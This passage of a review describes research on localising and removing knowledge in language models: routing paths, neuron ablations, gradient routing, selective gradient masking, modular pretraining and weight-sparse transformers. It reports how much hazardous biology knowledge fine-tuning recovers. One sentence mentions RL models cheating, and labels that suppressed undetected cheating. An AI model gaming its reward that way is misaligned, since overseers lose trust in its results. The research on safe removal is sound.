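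The researchers trained one model on ten languages and plotted the paths of new texts in two dimensions. Texts in different languages passed through the same layers in different orders. Each language had a reasonably distinct region in the plot, though the researchers report no measure of how distinct these regions are. Languages in the Latin script lay close together, which suggests that the paths partly reflect the form of the text.

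Another model learned from equal amounts of safe and harmful web text without seeing the labels. Rahmani and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the router's probabilities alone. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92 for single windows and 0.95 when they averaged over a whole text.

These figures overstate how much the path alone reveals, because the probabilities also cover layers the router didn't choose. A simpler method based on how often the router chose each layer for safe and harmful text scored 0.83 in cross-validation. The labels came from another classifier, so the scores measure agreement with that classifier. The researchers don't compare their result with a word-based classifier, although word counts alone work well for related categories such as toxic text.

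### Whether a category needs its path

The router may send harmful text along a different path even if the usual path would work just as well. To find out whether the different path is necessary, researchers have to disable the experts or force the text along another path.

| Study | Intervention | Measured on | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Disabled committee experts, one layer at a time | All exam questions together | Random experts, separate domains |
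| Herbst and colleagues | None | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Disabled each collection's top neurons | Tests from the same domain | Tests from other domains |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Forced the order of the layers | Sudoku and mazes | Languages, harmful text |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, disabling the committee in a single layer reduced accuracy from 39 per cent to between 3 and 19 per cent, and the model often gave no answer. In layer 10, where the committee is one expert, accuracy fell to 9 per cent. The model relies on the committee, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically disable other experts for comparison. Removing any expert with as much routing weight might reduce accuracy just as much.

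Zhou and colleagues did include a random control. When they disabled the top 10 per cent of neurons for code, scores on two programming tests fell to at most 0.4 per cent in all six models. When they disabled the top neurons for mathematics, the models solved about 1 per cent or less of a set of school maths problems. Disabling a random 10 per cent of neurons never lowered any test score by more than 16 points.

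However, disabling a collection's top neurons might have made the models fail at everything else too. Only 28 to 40 per cent of those neurons were unique to the collection at the 6.25 per cent cut-off, so disabling all of them would probably affect other subjects. In the ordinary model, researchers measured the loss on both code and biology, and disabling the neurons for either subject spared the other.

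One comparison suggests some selectivity, though for format rather than subject. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 84 per cent on a Chinese multiple-choice exam. Disabling the neurons for free Chinese text lowered the score to 77 per cent, while disabling the same number of neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37 per cent.

The only evidence from forced paths concerns puzzles. Rahmani and colleagues trained models on five strategies for sudoku and five for mazes, and recorded the typical path for each. When they removed the instruction that named the strategy and forced one of these paths, the model followed the matching strategy almost every time. The path therefore controls the strategy, but the training made this likely. For sudoku, only the router received the instruction, so the strategy could reach the rest of the model only through the router's choice of path. Training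 on ordinary text doesn't impose this constraint. Nobody forced harmless text along the path for harmful text to see what would change.

A developer who wants less sales talk could block the experts that sales pitches use most. The router would then select others, which might do the same job, as backup heads do. A fair test would compare this with blocking random experts that have the same total routing weight, and count the sales claims and hazard warnings that remain in each case. If the two kinds of text share most of their experts, the developer would do better to target neurons, or to train the model to keep the categories apart, as researchers have done by moving hazardous knowledge into chosen experts.

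In two model families, this method's ranking of neurons changed noticeably when developers first trained the model on example answers, but hardly at all in later training stages (correlations above 0.99). A developer could therefore locate the neurons after that first stage and probably still find them in the finished model.

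## Training a model to keep categories apart

If an ordinary model appears to have no separate parts for two categories, a developer can try to create such parts during training. Researchers have confined what a model learns from one category to chosen parameters and then deleted those parameters. In small models, this removes a language or subject about as thoroughly as leaving its texts out of the training data, but it also weakens related knowledge. Another approach forces most of a model's weights to zero, which makes circuits for simple tasks much smaller but the model far less efficient.

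These experiments show that a transformer can keep categories apart, not that ordinary training leads it to do so.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, by an amount that depends on the weight's gradient. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, where 1 allows the change and 0 blocks it.

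Suppose training on a text about viruses would change weight A by 0.02 and weight B by 0.03. If the mask is 0 for A and 1 for B, only B changes, so B stores what the model learns from this text. The model still uses both weights to make its prediction.

In one experiment, whenever the next token was "California", the researchers masked the gradients in the middle layers for all but one entry of the hidden state. After training, that entry was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not masked gradients for those tokens. Increasing the entry made the model write about California.

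Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread from labelled to related text. They suggest that the labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region, which then help the model predict similar unlabelled text. Since this reduces the error on that text, the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

A test on virology was less clean, because the removal was selective only after the model had been repaired. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. The researchers then repaired the model with a little training on general text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two examples. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on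 virology and 0.03 above it on general text.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology:

1. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. These are the forget parameters, and all the others are the retain parameters.
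2. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to label the articles. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They marked a random tenth of the other articles as retain data and left the rest unlabelled.
3. On biology articles, the model made its predictions with all its parameters. In the backward pass, the researchers calculated every gradient and then set those of the retain parameters to zero, so only the forget parameters learned.
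4. On retain articles, they set the forget parameters to zero in the forward pass. The retain parameters therefore had to learn to work without them.
5. On unlabelled articles, they trained the whole model as usual.
6. After training, they permanently set the forget parameters to zero.

The original method blocked gradients at the neurons' activity, which also distorted the changes to earlier parts of the network. Shilov and colleagues block only the final change to each parameter, so the forget parameters receive the same gradients as in ordinary training.

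They compared this model with two others, one trained without the biology articles and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. To make the losses easier to interpret, they estimated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach each one. A penalty of 38 per cent means that an ordinary model would need 62 per cent of the computation.

| Test articles | Gradient masking | Biology filtered out | Biology and related subjects filtered out |
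|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General topics | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Gradient masking removed the most knowledge of biology. At any given level of performance on other topics, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as the researchers wanted. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general topics because the researchers used the computation saved by filtering to train them on more general articles.

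The researchers also tested whether the knowledge was gone or only suppressed. They trained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the ordinary model's loss on biology. The masked model needed 350 steps, about as many as the filtered models (325 and 350). Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) further trains a finished model to push its hidden states for unwanted text in a random direction. A model treated this way needed only 50 steps.

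The masked model's slightly weaker general ability could have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at a similar general ability. The masked model still took about as long to relearn the removed knowledge as the model filtered only for biology, but it recovered faster at first, which suggests that the method removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

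All these results measure how well a model predicts text. The models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities. Removing knowledge from a model also wouldn't stop a user from supplying it in a prompt.

### A module for each category

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several categories at once. Each layer has a large core MLP block and a small extra module for each category. During training, text from a category passes through the core and that category's module. It always updates the module's weights but updates the core's weights only some of the time. After training, a developer can switch each module on or off.

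The experiment on children's stories comes closest to separating two kinds of product text, because the stories are similar in form and differ mainly in topic. The dataset has 48 topics, and the researchers gave four of them their own modules. They measured performance by the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss.

With only the module for alien encounters switched on, the model scored 0.99 on stories about aliens and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A model that had never trained on deadline stories scored 0.65 on them. The modules therefore separated the topics about as well as filtering the training data did.

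A topic's score stays far above zero even without its module, because the model can learn most of what it needs to write a story about a deadline from other stories. Similarly, a model without a sales module could still describe a product and could probably write some kind of sales pitch.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With different modules switched on, this model performed nearly as well as five models trained on separately filtered data. Removal became more effective as model size increased, up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

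### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods must be applied while the model is first learning the category. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead started with three trained mixture-of-experts models and moved hazardous knowledge into new experts that they could delete. Experts that specialise without such training usually handle many subjects, so deleting them would remove more unrelated knowledge.

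For biology, the researchers added eight experts to each layer by copying the ones that the router used much more for biology texts than for general texts. They also scaled down the originals. In further training, biology texts changed only the new experts, and general texts changed only the old ones. Both kinds of text also changed the router, which learned to send biology to the new experts. Finally, the researchers deleted the new experts and used RMU to remove some of the remaining knowledge.

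The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
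| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the experts lowered Intern-S2's score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent. The effect was specific to those experts, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts left the score at 78.9 per cent. Much of the knowledge stayed in the model after the deletion, and RMU removed much of what remained.

The experts hold enough knowledge to restore what the other steps remove. Adding the experts back to the cleaned version of Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. A company could therefore give the full model to approved researchers and release the cleaned version to the public.

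For Qwen3.5, the 63.0 per cent in the table is a better guide to what people could recover by fine-tuning the public model than the 42.8 per cent that Jin and colleagues emphasise. The lower score comes from an experiment in which they reattached the new experts during fine-tuning, so that these could absorb anything related to biology, and deleted them again afterwards. People who download the public model wouldn't have those experts. Even 63.0 per cent may be too low, because the researchers had removed the life-science texts from the fine-tuning data. The method still resists fine-tuning better than RMU alone.

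### Forcing most weights to zero

The methods described so far require someone to choose the categories. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make all circuits simpler without using labels. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron is then connected to only a few entries of the hidden state, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many parts.

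The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

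The circuits were sufficient for their tasks when the researchers set the rest of the model to its average activity. They were also necessary, since performance fell sharply when the researchers disabled them.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

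A circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The predicted mistake occurred in the intact sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Small circuits aren't necessarily separate, though. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Other tasks could use the remaining 32, so disabling the circuit might harm those tasks too.

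### What individual weights do

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a single weight has one recognisable use across all kinds of text. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a quotation mark".

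To test a rule on new text, the researchers disabled the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then did the reverse. They scored each rule as follows:

recovery = share of the lost performance that returns when the weight works only where the rule applies

inverse = share that returns when the weight works only where the rule doesn't apply

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

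If 80 per cent of the lost performance returns in the first test and 10 per cent in the second, the score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9 (1 − 0.1). A rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens.

In repeated tests on new text, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed. Of two models with the same architecture trained on children's stories, 9.6 per cent passed in the one with sparse weights and 1.5 per cent in the one without. In another ordinary model, only 0.4 per cent passed.

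Sparse training makes more weights interpretable, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. Even the weights that have one may respond to specific wording rather than to a broad category. For example, one matters mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

### Missing labels

Gradient routing needs labels, and labels for web text are often poor. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98 per cent of the relevant texts, but fewer than half of the texts it flags are hazardous. A developer who has labels could more simply leave the labelled texts out of training.

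The best argument for routing is that it copes better with missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the forget parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

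leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 = 0.007

With filtering, leakage would be 1, because the model would learn normally from all the unlabelled Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the forget parameters, as expected from absorption. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage when they removed half of all labels. The subjects they wanted to remove then scored 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, where a lower score means better removal.

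The labels in these two experiments were missing at random, but real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text. A classifier might recognise warnings about fire but not about drug interactions. Absorption may help with such gaps too. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found that labelling some forms of cheating could also suppress forms that their detector always missed.

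Another problem is that a warning is often one sentence on a page of sales copy. Labelling whole documents, as Shilov and colleagues did, would put both in the same category. Cloud and colleagues routed individual tokens, so a developer could in principle label each sentence separately. But the model would still process the warning in the context of the sales copy, and the researchers didn't test whether routing can separate two purposes within one text.

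### Overlapping knowledge

Useful and hazardous knowledge overlap, so removing hazardous knowledge also removes some useful knowledge. Routing can reduce this loss, but no method avoids it entirely. Selective gradient masking weakened the Wikipedia model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment much more than its general knowledge. It still removed less useful knowledge than filtering out all these subjects did, and it removed more knowledge of biology.

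Removing an expert can also damage knowledge the model was meant to keep. After Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology from Intern-S2, the model answered 68.2 per cent of exam questions on biology and health correctly, compared with 85.8 per cent after RMU alone. On other subjects, the two versions scored 83.2 and 84.2 per cent. The damage can also extend to less obviously related subjects. When the researchers removed cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4, its score on school maths problems fell from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent.

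Warnings and sales copy about a heater overlap similarly, since both draw on facts about what the heater does. If the model learned some of those facts mainly from sales copy, deleting a sales module could remove them and make the warnings less accurate. Before deleting the module, a developer should disable it temporarily and test whether the model can still produce the facts that its warnings need.

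### Compute and ability

The penalty for separating categories depends heavily on the method. Selective gradient masking had a general penalty of only about 5 per cent in the Wikipedia experiment. Modules can even save computation if a developer needs several versions of a model. Roland and colleagues replaced five training runs with one in their experiment, but they warn that building such a system for commercial use would take considerable effort.

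Gao and colleagues describe their sparse-weight models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between ability and simple circuits, but the researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They are also trying to explain ordinary models by linking them to sparse ones, but the results are preliminary.

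A developer may also want to keep a full version of the model for trusted users. Shilov and colleagues' standard settings are poorly suited to this, because the model learns little biology even before they delete anything (a penalty of 85 per cent). When they let biology texts change some of the shared parameters, the penalty fell to 30 per cent before deletion and was still 88 per cent afterwards. This change made the full model much more useful but the removal slightly less thorough.
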